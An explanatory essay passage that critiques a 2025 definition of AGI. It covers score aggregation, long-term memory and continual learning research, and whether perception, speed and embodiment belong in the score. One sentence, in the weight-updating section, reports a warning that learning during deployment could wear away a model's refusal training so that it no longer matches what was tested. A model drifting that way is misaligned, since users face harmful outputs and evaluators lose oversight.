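Abilities can also partly substitute for one another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", such as using a long context window in place of long-term memory or a search engine in place of reliable recall. They regard these workarounds as brittle and often resource-intensive, which is fair, but people use them because they work to some extent. A model's weakest ability therefore doesn't set a strict limit on what it can do.

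Their example of a system with amnesia shows how the strict view can go wrong. With full marks in nine domains and zero in storage, the system gets 90% from the ordinary average and about 38% from Fourati's measure. A system that scored 40% in every domain would get 40% from both, so Fourati's measure ranks it slightly above the one with amnesia. Few people would say that someone with severe amnesia is less intelligent than someone who struggles with everything. The 38% understates what the system with amnesia can do in an afternoon at least as badly as the 90% overstates what it can do over a long project.

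The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index is a well-known precedent for using a geometric mean. The index combines measures of health, education and income for each country. In 2010 the Programme switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that doing well on one measure would no longer fully make up for doing badly on another. A country with ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would score 0.60 under the old rule and about 0.55 under the new one.

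The change is mild because countries don't have ratings of zero. A health rating of zero, for instance, corresponds to a life expectancy of 20 years, well below that of any country today. The precedent therefore supports a geometric mean when zero marks a meaningful lower limit and nothing being rated is close to it, but the 2025 definition meets neither condition.

### Minimum ratings and profiles

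A simpler way to keep a high total from hiding a serious weakness is to also require a minimum rating in every domain. If the minimum were seven points, GPT-4 would meet it in one domain and GPT-5 in four. This method needs no exponent or floor, and anyone can see which domains fall short. Like any pass mark, though, it would exaggerate small differences near the threshold.

Somebody also has to set the minimums. Reynolds argues that evidence can't settle where they should be, because that depends on which failures a user will accept in exchange for other benefits. A law firm might reject any system that cites nonexistent cases, however good it is with numbers, while someone who only wants interviews transcribed would have no reason to care. Minimums for a general definition of AGI would have to come from a view about what general intelligence requires, and researchers don't agree on that.

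Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the cognitive profile, the list of separate ratings, and not just the AGI Score. A profile doesn't require domain weights or a rule for combining the ratings, and it's much more useful to someone choosing a system for a particular job. Profiles are also sometimes enough to rank two systems. For example, GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so every power mean gives it an equal or higher score.

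When two systems are each better at different things, their profiles don't show which is more general. A single number ranks them, but the ranking depends on a judgement about how much each weakness matters. People usually quote the number by itself, which makes that judgement easy to miss. The best compromise is probably to publish the profile with the ordinary sum and the lowest rating beside it. GPT-5's score would then be "57%, lowest domain 0%", which is much harder to misread than "57%" and nearly as short.

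Reynolds warns that a profile can also hide changes. If a model improves by 20 percentage points on half the questions in a domain and gets worse by 20 on the other half, its average stays the same. An experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions found a similar pattern. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the overall score was under one percentage point, but in the median comparison, scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.

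An unchanged score can also hide a serious fault that was there from the start. Reynolds therefore wants developers to keep the results for each question, along with the prompts and tool settings, so that others can check whether the failures matter for their own use. If those records are too sensitive to publish, an independent auditor could examine them instead.

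## Long-term memory storage and continual learning

Long-term memory storage is the ability to acquire new information from experience and keep it beyond the current session. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, but those scores depend partly on whether to count notes that a system saves and rereads later as memory.

### The tests

In each storage test, the grader shows the system something in one session and asks about it in a new one. Most example items require a gap of "48 hours' worth of experiences", and a few require a week's worth. The grader must switch off external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points as follows.

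| Kind of memory | What the system has to retain | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Links between names, faces, voices and facts | 2 | Name a speaker from a voice sample |
| Associative | Preferences and corrections | 1 | Use the user's new weight when working out their body mass index |
| Associative | Procedures | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher, given only its name |
| Meaningful | Stories | 1 | Explain the main conflict |
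| Meaningful | Films | 1 | Explain a character's motives |
| Meaningful | Past events | 1 | Say which of two topics the user raised first |
| Verbatim | Short sequences | 1 | Reproduce a limerick |
| Verbatim | Sets | 1 | List the words in a set |
| Verbatim | Designs | 1 | Redraw a labelled circuit diagram |

In the story test, the grader gives the system a new 3,000-word short story with several characters and interlocking plots. After the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experience, the grader opens a new session and asks about the main events, the characters' motives, the central conflicts and the themes. The system doesn't have to reproduce any sentences.

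The set test has the only numerical pass mark in the domain. The system sees 10 to 20 words and has to list them after the same gap. It must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers must be right. With a set of 20 words, a system that lists 18 of them and two wrong ones just passes, but one that lists 19 and three wrong ones fails because only 86% of its answers are right.

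Some of these tests would be hard for people. For example, few adults could list 18 of 20 unrelated words two days after reading them once. The instructions don't say how long the system may study the list.

Hendrycks and colleagues also don't explain what 48 hours' worth of experience means for a machine that does nothing between conversations. The amount of experience doesn't matter for a model that saves nothing, because opening a new session makes it fail. But it matters a lot for a system that learns by changing its weights, since each new thing it learns can damage what it learned before.

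### Why a language model forgets

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so a chatbot can refer to earlier messages in a conversation only if the harness resends them with each new one. A new session starts with an empty conversation, and the model is the same as it was before the first session.

Developers could let the weights change during use, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this would be risky with current methods. Malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and enough updates, even from well-meaning users, would probably make it forget its original training.

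There are four main remedies, and they differ in what they keep.

| Remedy | What it keeps | Does it last into a new session? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The full text | No | Cost, and a fixed limit |
| Summary of earlier context | What the model chose to write down | Only if the harness saves it | Missing details |
| Saved notes and retrieval | Files outside the model | Yes | Outdated notes, and notes that the search misses |
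| Updating the weights | Changes to the model itself | Yes | Damage to older knowledge |

### Longer contexts and summaries

Some models have a context window of a million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. That is enough to hold two days of nonstop reading. Someone who read 250 words a minute for all 32 waking hours would read 480,000 words, or roughly 640,000 tokens. Video would take up far more room.

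Hendrycks and colleagues object that relying on long contexts is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and can overload a model's attention. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. They also argue that this approach won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

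When the context window fills up, the harness can delete the oldest messages, or it can ask the model to summarise them and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much what the harness removes can affect performance. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games, in which players must work out the rules. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

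OpenAI then ran the same model in a harness that kept its reasoning and used compaction. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

A summary helps only if it includes the information that later questions require, and the model has to write it before the user asks them. If the summary records only that the user shared a limerick about a sailor, the model can say what the limerick was about but can't reproduce it.

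### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, each at several levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness let Astra write notes and carry them through each game. The other preserved its reasoning between moves and used compaction in longer games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
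| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The usually quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness, but they were obtained at different effort levels. At maximum effort, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, while the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $17,000.

The weights were the same in both harnesses, so the difference must come from what each harness let the model keep. Astra could work out the games in either harness, but in the standard one it lost much of what it had worked out. With its reasoning preserved, it did nearly as well at low effort as at high, presumably because it no longer had to repeat the same thinking. However, ARC Prize changed both reasoning preservation and compaction, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

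The comparison also shows that saved notes can be a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them, even when they are as unusually precise as Astra's. In the standard harness, Astra invented a compact shorthand to record the positions of objects, the controls and its unfinished plans.

None of this is evidence of storage over days. The human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, and Astra had to retain what it learned only until the end of a game. To test storage, an evaluator would close the session, give the system two days of unrelated work and then ask it how one of the games had worked. A harness could save the reasoning and reload it for this test, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether the model could find the relevant part among everything else it had saved.

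### Saved notes and retrieval

Notes can outlast a session because the harness saves them in files or a database and puts some of them into the context window next time. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation when a search selects the notes. In September 2026 the technology writer Ben Thompson defined AGI as AI that learns continuously, which he said current language models don't do. Reece (2026) accepted the definition but replied that the memory of these systems is now so good that "it's almost indistinguishable from learning". His folder of notes, written by OpenAI's coding tool Codex, had grown to seven megabytes.

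Seven megabytes of plain text is over a million words, which is more than most context windows can hold. The harness therefore has to select which notes to show the model, and the model can't use the rest.

The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good* argues that notes and summaries are functionally the same, because in both the model compresses information for a later copy of itself. AI companies already train models to write good summaries, so the post predicts that notes will also improve and become a useful but unglamorous form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027.

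The benchmark results are less encouraging. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems get better at a job with experience. In one of the six jobs, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and scores higher if it makes fewer searches. A system that works out the naming scheme early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

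A strong model might do well at this without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every question. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the experience had produced:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The highest average gain across the six jobs was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation in its context window. For two of the three models the researchers tested both ways, this simple method beat a notepad that the model updated at every turn.

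| Model | Gain with the whole conversation | Gain with its own notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping the full conversation. Mem0, a program that automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, the same as the full conversation. Claude with a notepad was also the best system at carrying knowledge over when the conditions of a job changed, which matters for long-term storage, though it was slower to pick up what was new.

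Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Saving such a belief in a file makes it last longer. The main advantage of notes is that they still work when the conversation has become too long to keep in context, but this benchmark barely tested that because its sequences were only tens of problems long.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness carries notes and other saved state from one task to the next. The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level it failed.

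The scoring lowers those figures, so they are weaker evidence of poor learning than they seem. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reached would complete about 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵) and pass about 46% of the levels, because each failure also rules out the levels after it. The best system's results were almost exactly the same. The later levels may be harder, in which case a steady pass rate could reflect a good deal of learning. The headline results can't show how much of the failure comes from memory and how much from the difficulty of the work.

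Better memory wouldn't solve everything. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a customer service benchmark in which an agent has to apply a bank's internal policies, which it hasn't seen in training. Leading models succeed about 25% of the time. The best models still reach only about 40% when testers put the relevant documents in the prompt, so perfect recall of those documents would leave most of the failures in place.

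Benchmarks like these measure a broader ability than the 2025 definition covers. Continual learning should make a system better at later tasks, whereas most of the storage tests only require it to recall what it saw. For example, a system could reproduce a limerick from a file every time and still repeat the same mistake at work each week.

### Updating the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts a model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights instead of all the original ones. Knowledge stored in weights doesn't fill up the context window, and the model doesn't have to search for it. But the same weights contribute to many abilities, so a change that teaches a model one thing can erase another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known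 about it since 1989.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) describes an experiment close to this suggestion. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 20 invented facts one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The researchers then asked the model questions that weren't in the training data, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

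The results depended heavily on how the facts were taught. When training repeated the same statement of each fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly after learning the twentieth. When training used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Other training methods gave 13% to 31%. A model that had the fact in its prompt answered 91% correctly, but under a more lenient marking scheme.

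In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the teaching method separately for each stage. These are the percentages of questions about the first fact that it still answered correctly:

| How they taught the ten later facts | First fact taught by repetition | First fact taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| By repetition | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| With varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

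Whether the model retained the first fact depended on how it learned everything afterwards, not on how well it had learned that fact. A user who wants a system to remember something can't control this later learning.

The forgotten facts hadn't disappeared entirely. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, the statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of its increase in probability from training. Part of the problem may be access, as when a person can't recall a name but would recognise it. That is encouraging for researchers, but traces that a model can't use don't count in a storage test.

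The 46% result is well below the 90% required on the set test, and 48 hours of experience would contain far more than 20 facts. The tests aren't equivalent, because many of O'Neill and colleagues' questions required the model to apply a fact. Larger models might also do better. But the experiment shows that the kind of module Hendrycks and colleagues describe doesn't yet work reliably, even for short sentences.

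Learning whole skills involves similar trade-offs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a slightly larger Qwen model as it learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. A system can therefore forget when its instructions are rewritten, even if its weights don't change. The only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks was a form of self-distillation, which trains the model on each new task while also pulling it towards its previous behaviour.

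The same cautious updates made self-distillation bad at replacing old facts. Another test used statements from Wikipedia that had changed between November 2025 and February 2026. The distillation methods had trouble replacing the old versions, a problem the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, handled the changes best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. A good long-term memory has to keep most things and replace a few, and none of the eight methods did both well.

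There may also be a limit on how much a model can learn this way. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that confines each update to a small range around the original weights. The paper estimates that, without a separate step to consolidate what the model has learned, the model's lifetime capacity is about three times what it learns from a first task. Twelve updates use up 90% of that capacity.

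Some reports of models that change their own weights have little to do with memory. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a model that examined its failures on maths problems, edited its weights so that it was less likely to run out of space before answering, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on new problems. The edit improved the model's skill, but it wouldn't help the model recall a story from the day before.

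Even a reliable method would bring problems that notes don't have. Removing one incorrect fact from billions of weights is hard, whereas a company can just delete an incorrect note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that updates could gradually erase the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, since the same weights hold its abilities and its safety training. The model people were using a month after release would then differ from the one tested beforehand.

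### Whether saved notes count

Hendrycks and colleagues call retrieval, like long contexts, a "capability contortion". They think retrieval hides two separate faults: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experience. They worry that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

One reply is that people use notes too. A doctor who reads a patient's file before an appointment isn't cheating, and patients care about how the doctor performs with the file. By the same reasoning, a grader should rate the whole system, including its memory files, because that is what people use. *Continual Learning Exam* defines learning to include updates to an agent's weights, the state saved in its harness, or both. *a bad definition of agi* adds that a score of 0% is unsurprising when the rules disable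 tools. It accepts that a test without tools may have some use, but says it is unclear how Hendrycks and colleagues decided that it did.

The analogy with the doctor is limited because a doctor who reads a file can also remember the last appointment and knows which file to look for. Someone who remembered nothing from before this morning could get through the day with good notes, but we would still say they had a severe memory problem. Psychologists also don't let people take notes during memory tests, since the results would then measure the notes instead of the person's memory.

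A better argument for excluding files is that they make part of the test trivial. Any phone can store a limerick for two days and reproduce it perfectly, so if files count, the points for short sequences and sets mostly show that a system can store files. The argument is weaker for the other parts. To apply a user's preferences without a reminder, a system has to do more than save them in a usable form. It also has to notice that something is a preference and recognise a week later that it applies.

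The testing rules don't settle whether a model may use saved notes or facts. They require that "External tools (e.g., internet search) must be disabled", and search is the only example. A notes folder that a model opens with a search command looks like an external tool, but many products insert saved facts into the context window automatically, without the model using a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues say the rules are meant to separate long-term storage from working memory, and the new session already does that.

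Their discussion is also ambiguous about whether notes should count. They treat retrieval as a workaround, which suggests that notes shouldn't. But they describe the missing ability as "a persistent, updatable store for private interactions and evolving contexts", and a folder of notes that the system maintains for itself fits that description quite well. They say only that a memory system "might" be a module that adjusts the weights.

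ARC Prize faced a similar disagreement over its two harnesses. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, but it now publishes labeled results from both. This works because readers who disagree about which harness is fair can still agree on the results from each.

### Whether a zero would still stand

If storage has to be in the weights, current models still get zero, because developers keep the weights fixed after release. Better reasoning or longer context couldn't change this. *Continual Learning*, an essay about the 2025 definition, concludes from the zeros that "we are effectively at zero progress" on storage. That was a fair description of the products at the time, but it's too pessimistic about the research, since retaining 46% of what is taught is far from reliable but clearly better than retaining 1%.

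If built-in notes count, a score of zero is probably out of date. A system that saves text could plausibly earn up to six points, for preferences, procedures, stories, past events, short sequences and sets. The other four points depend largely on faces, voices, films and diagrams, so a system would have to save the images and recordings, or describe them precisely enough to recognise or redraw them later. Six is only an estimate, because there are no published results for newer models, and the failures on *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that a system could lose some of those points by taking bad notes.

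Even GPT-5's score of zero is ambiguous. ChatGPT could already save facts about its users when Hendrycks and colleagues rated the model. They comment only that both models lack "appreciable" storage, so readers can't tell whether the graders switched the feature off or tried it and found it failed.

Graders could avoid the problem by giving two ratings for storage, one with all saved files switched off and one with the product's built-in memory. The first would stay at zero until developers let models update their weights. The second would show whether users have to repeat on Wednesday what they explained on Monday.

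## Whether sight, hearing, speed and movement belong in the score

Researchers disagree about whether sight, hearing and speed belong in a measure of general intelligence. The 2025 definition gives each of them ten points. It gives none to movement, touch or smell, although CHC theory includes all three as broad abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure "the capabilities of the mind" and not the quality of its sensors and actuators (the parts of a machine that act on the world, such as motors). But this rule doesn't separate the abilities they included from the ones they left out.

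### Minds, sensors and motors

Hearing meets the rule fairly easily. A grader usually gives the system a recording, so microphone quality hardly matters, and most of the tasks depend on what the system does with the sound. One task is to say "glint" without the "l", and another is to decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

Touch could qualify in the same way. A grader could give a system the pressure readings from a robot's fingertips and ask whether the robot was holding silk or denim. For movement, the grader could provide a simulated arm. Two of the definition's existing tasks already come close to testing movement. A visual reasoning item shows several coloured paths and asks which one a zip should follow to start closing a suitcase, and a speed task asks the system to move a virtual mouse. *a bad definition of agi* accuses the definition of drawing "gerrymandered borders" around human-like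 intelligence, and including a virtual mouse but not a hand looks like a fair example. The most likely reason is practical, since many current models accept images and sound but very few accept touch.

The rule gives a stronger reason to exclude two things that the definition includes. One is a natural-sounding voice, which is worth two points even though a voice is a kind of actuator. The other is reaction time, which depends on the hardware that runs a model as well as on the model.

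### How much of the score needs eyes and ears

Vision and hearing account for 20 points, but five other domains also have tasks with images, sound, video or a screen. These bring the total to 37 points, by a count of the appendices.

| Domain | Points | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 10 | Everything |
| Auditory processing | 10 | Everything |
| Working memory | 8 | Everything except memory for text |
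| Long-term memory storage | 4 | Faces and voices, films, designs |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 2 | Raven's matrices in pictures |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 2 | Naming pictures, sketching |
| Speed | 1 | Moving a pointer |

The count is approximate because, for example, one of the storage tasks for faces and voices has a text version. About six more points have tasks of both kinds, such as simple reaction time, where the signal can be a written instruction or a blue flash. A flawless system that could handle only text would score about 63%, or about 57% if it also lost those six points.

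GPT-5 earned 12 to 14 of the 37 points. The exact number is unclear because the published ratings don't show whether its two points for induction came from puzzles in words or in pictures. That is about a third, compared with roughly 70% of the other 63 points. Its ratings for vision and hearing, which together come to half the available points, therefore understate how much worse it was with images and sound than with text. Later models still have some of this weakness, as their scores on the clock-reading test show.

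The next table shows how the totals change when the score includes different things. Each row rescales the available points to 100%.

| What the score includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| No vision or hearing | 34% | 59% |
| No speed | 27% | 60% |
| No vision, hearing or speed | 34% | 63% |
| None of the 37 points above | 43% | 68–71% |
| Ten domains, plus one for physical abilities | 25% | 52% |
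| Ten domains, plus smell, touch, sense of movement and motor skill | 19% | 41% |

The last two rows assume that a chatbot scores zero on physical abilities. Dropping vision and hearing barely changes GPT-5's total because it earned half of those 20 points, which is close to its rate on the rest of the test. Adding the four physical abilities that CHC theory lists would change the total much more.

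A developer could easily pick the most flattering row. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the 2025 definition gives some protection against this, because its ten domains were fixed in advance and nobody can drop one where a system scores poorly without openly revising the definition. But fixing the list in advance doesn't show that it was the right list.

### The speed domain

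The ten speed tasks are searching, comparing, reading, writing, arithmetic, simple reactions, reactions with a choice, spotting small differences, judging two things against each other, and moving a pointer. To earn each point, a system has to match the speed of the average well-educated adult, and its thinking time counts.

Some of these tasks are almost impossible for a language model to fail. For reading, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring how long a model takes to start its answer after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. That is about 75,000 words, which would take a person five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Other tasks, such as tests of reaction time, are very hard for a model to pass. People respond to a flash of light in about a quarter of a second, and an online chatbot can take that long just to receive the request and send something back.

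GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned speed points only for reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-4's inability to see or hear, which Hendrycks and colleagues blame for its other failures, can't fully explain them. Two of the failed tasks have only text examples, such as finding mismatched names in two lists or choosing the larger of 5.11 and 5.9. GPT-4 got zero for both, even though it could read them and had no thinking mode. The paper gives no timings, so readers can't tell how close either model came.

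The penalty for time spent reasoning is easier to defend. A person takes perhaps a second to say whether 14 and 9 are both even or both odd. A model that first writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second takes four seconds longer than it needs to. Recognising that a question is easy and answering it immediately is a mental skill, and a model that deliberates over everything lacks it.

But a busy server can cause the same delay. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that a model's response time depends on hardware and computational load, regardless of how hard people find the question. If OpenAI ran GPT-5 on much faster chips, its total might rise by as much as seven points without any improvement in its answers. It earned the same number of points for on-the-spot reasoning. Psychologists don't have this problem when testing people, because a person can't switch to a faster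 brain.

Speed also affects points in other domains. The fluency tasks usually have a 60-second limit, and one of the voice points requires conversation without long delays. The picture-naming task includes the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and slow down if the word spells a different colour. To pass, a system must slow down by less than 90 milliseconds. An online model's response times can easily vary by more than that between identical requests, so a grader would need many trials for a reliable result.

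Reynolds objects to giving speed the same weight as memory or knowledge. A system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, even if it is fast, whereas slowness is a lesser flaw in a knowledgeable system. This seems right, because we would still consider someone intelligent if they solved every problem correctly but took an hour over each.

Still, some abilities are useless without speed. A system that needs a minute to notice a car pulling out can't drive. The speed required depends on the job, so reporting response times, and the hardware that produced them, beside the other ratings would be more informative than making speed a tenth of the total.

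### Rhythm, voices, pictures and the mouse

Rhythm is worth one point. The system has to repeat a drum pattern, continue a beat, or say whether two rhythms are the same. CHC theory has a narrow ability for this because people differ in it, but plenty of people who can't keep a beat do well at everything else. It is therefore reasonable to include rhythm in a broad survey of human abilities, but odd to require it for AGI. GPT-5 got no points for rhythm or musical judgement.

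Voice quality and conversation are worth three points, as many as speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement put together. A program that reads text aloud without understanding it could earn two of the three by sounding natural, which is as many points as knowledge of science is worth.

Generating images and video, an admittedly indirect measure of imagination, is also worth three points. Some of the tasks test more than picture quality. One is an image of Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups, with Lincoln barefoot and Washington in boots. A system that puts the boots on Lincoln has failed to match the details to the right person. Another is a horse with eight legs, which a system can't produce just by imitating ordinary photographs of horses. But simple images, such as a golden retriever in a park, test much less imagination and also earn a full point.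 A person who can't draw could show the same understanding by describing the scene in detail, but the definition gives no credit for that here.

For the pointer task, the system might have to draw circles, sketch a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, or close browser tabs one at a time by clicking each X. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that an AGI has a body, so they allow a virtual mouse. They relate the task to the CHC ability of movement time, but moving a virtual pointer takes a program almost no time once it has the coordinates. The slow part is finding the X on the screen, so the task mostly measures how quickly the system can see.

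### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think leaving out the body is a serious mistake. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. The paper suggests that language models may have only "simulated" general intelligence, and that bodies may be the way to achieve real general intelligence.

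The argument from known examples is weak because the examples can share traits that intelligence doesn't require. All the agreed examples of intelligent agents are descended from sea creatures, for instance, and nobody thinks an AGI has to be.

A better argument explains what a body does for a mind. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) lists four roles that supporters of this view give it:

- The world corrects mistakes. A child who expects a tower of blocks to stand sees it fall.
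- Words get their meaning from sensing and acting, as "heavy" does from lifting things.
- Acting on things shows what causes what, which is hard to learn by watching alone.
- People have similar bodies, which helps them mean the same things by the same words.

Something other than a body may also be able to fill these roles. When a coding agent runs its program and gets an error message, something outside it corrects its mistakes. It can also change one line at a time to find out which one caused the error. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that symbols need grounding, meaning a way to give them meanings that fit the outside world. They argue that a body is one way to provide grounding, and that grounding combined with interaction is enough to produce intelligent agents.

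*Abduction Without a Body?* addresses the narrower question of whether a system needs a body to come up with new scientific hypotheses. People who think it does often cite Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which draws on how falling and being pushed feel. The paper accepts that bodies helped people create scientific concepts and matter for how children develop, but argues that reasoning with those concepts doesn't require having a body at the time. On this view, a machine without muscles could use the concept of force because people had already worked it out with the help of their bodies.

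*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a similar view on the wider question of whether general intelligence requires a body. It finds good evidence that human concepts grew out of sensing and moving, but concludes that this doesn't show a body is necessary. Evidence about how people acquired their concepts doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring them.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a different problem for the 2025 definition, which scores vision without movement. On the enactive view, perceiving is a skill that depends on what a particular body can do and how it explores. For example, someone unsure of a mug's shape turns it round or leans to one side. A test that uses photographs leaves out this exploration. Even the definition's navigation task uses video that somebody else filmed, so the system can't choose where to look. Putting a model in a robot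 wouldn't necessarily help because, according to the paper, robotics still relies mainly on systems that learn from ready-made data, with separate modules for different jobs.

If a body were necessary, the definition would need a minimum rating for physical ability that high scores in other domains couldn't offset. Adding physical ability as an eleventh domain wouldn't be enough, because a system with no body and full marks in the other ten would still score 91%.

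### Schemes that score the body separately

The Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto introduced in 2021, does give the body a score. Its purpose is to judge how closely a machine works like a human mind, and generality is one of its three parts. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* turns it into numbers. For each of its five CHC-based domains, a system gets 1 if it covers the domain, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Sensory and motor ability then counts for half of the result, because of research on how much human thinking depends on perception and action:

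generality = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor ability)

The paper also tries giving all five domains equal weight.

| System | What it does | Body counts for half | Body counts for a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | General text, some images | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| CogSketch | Finds analogies between sketches | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| MET-CL | Produces metaphors | 0.125 | 0.20 |
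| Structure-Mapping Engine | Finds analogies | 0.063 | 0.10 |

Every system gets zero for sensory and motor ability, so the change of weight multiplies all the scores by 1.6 and doesn't affect the ranking. It would matter a lot for a robot with full sensory and motor ability and no other skills, which would score 0.50 under the first rule, level with the language models, but only 0.20 under the second. Giving sensory and motor ability half the weight seems far too much for a measure of breadth.

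*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* applies the first rule to Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. Centaur gets full marks for mathematics, reasoning and language but zero for vision and the body, for a total score of 0.37. With equal weights, it would score 0.60. Under the first rule, adding vision would raise its score by 0.125 and adding a body would raise it by 0.5.

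These numbers aren't comparable with AGI Scores because they depend mostly on whether a system covers a domain and very little on how well it performs there. Language models get full marks for reasoning even though the same paper cites a test in which GPT-4 solved fewer than 4 of 40 abstract puzzles and the median person solved 15.

The grid also treats speed differently. It leaves speed out of generality and instead rates how close a machine's response time is to a person's:

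timing = 1 ÷ (1 + |machine's time − person's time| ÷ person's time)

On the grid, a machine that takes twice as long as a person gets 0.5, and one that takes half as long gets 0.67. Under the 2025 definition, the faster machine would get the full point. It gets a lower score on the grid because a large difference in timing, in either direction, suggests that the machine solves the problem differently. This scoring makes sense when the aim is to explain human thinking, but only if timing reflects the mental process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives Centaur no timing score, partly because its response time depends on hardware.

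### Blind people, deaf people and computers

A blind person who was perfect at everything else in the 2025 definition would lose roughly 20 to 25 points, all ten for vision and the rest for things like visual memory, picture puzzles and sketching. A deaf person could lose about 13. Neither blindness nor deafness makes a person less generally intelligent. When psychologists test a blind person, they leave out the visual tests instead of marking them as failures. Scoring GPT-4 the same way would raise its result from 27% to 43%.

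One reply is that the definition measures versatility, and a system that can't see is less versatile. Also, blind people learn about shape and space through touch and movement, which the definition leaves out, while a text-only model has only descriptions. Dropping the visual tests could therefore hide a gap in the model's understanding of space that blind people don't have.

Others doubt that failures like these bear on general intelligence at all. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they think this is clear once people make fair comparisons and avoid "anthropocentric biases". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* is more cautious. It argues that failing at something seemingly obvious doesn't by itself rule out outstanding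 general intelligence, and that doing very well on one kind of task doesn't establish broad ability. On that view, neither GPT-5's trouble with clocks nor its full marks in mathematics would settle whether it is generally intelligent.

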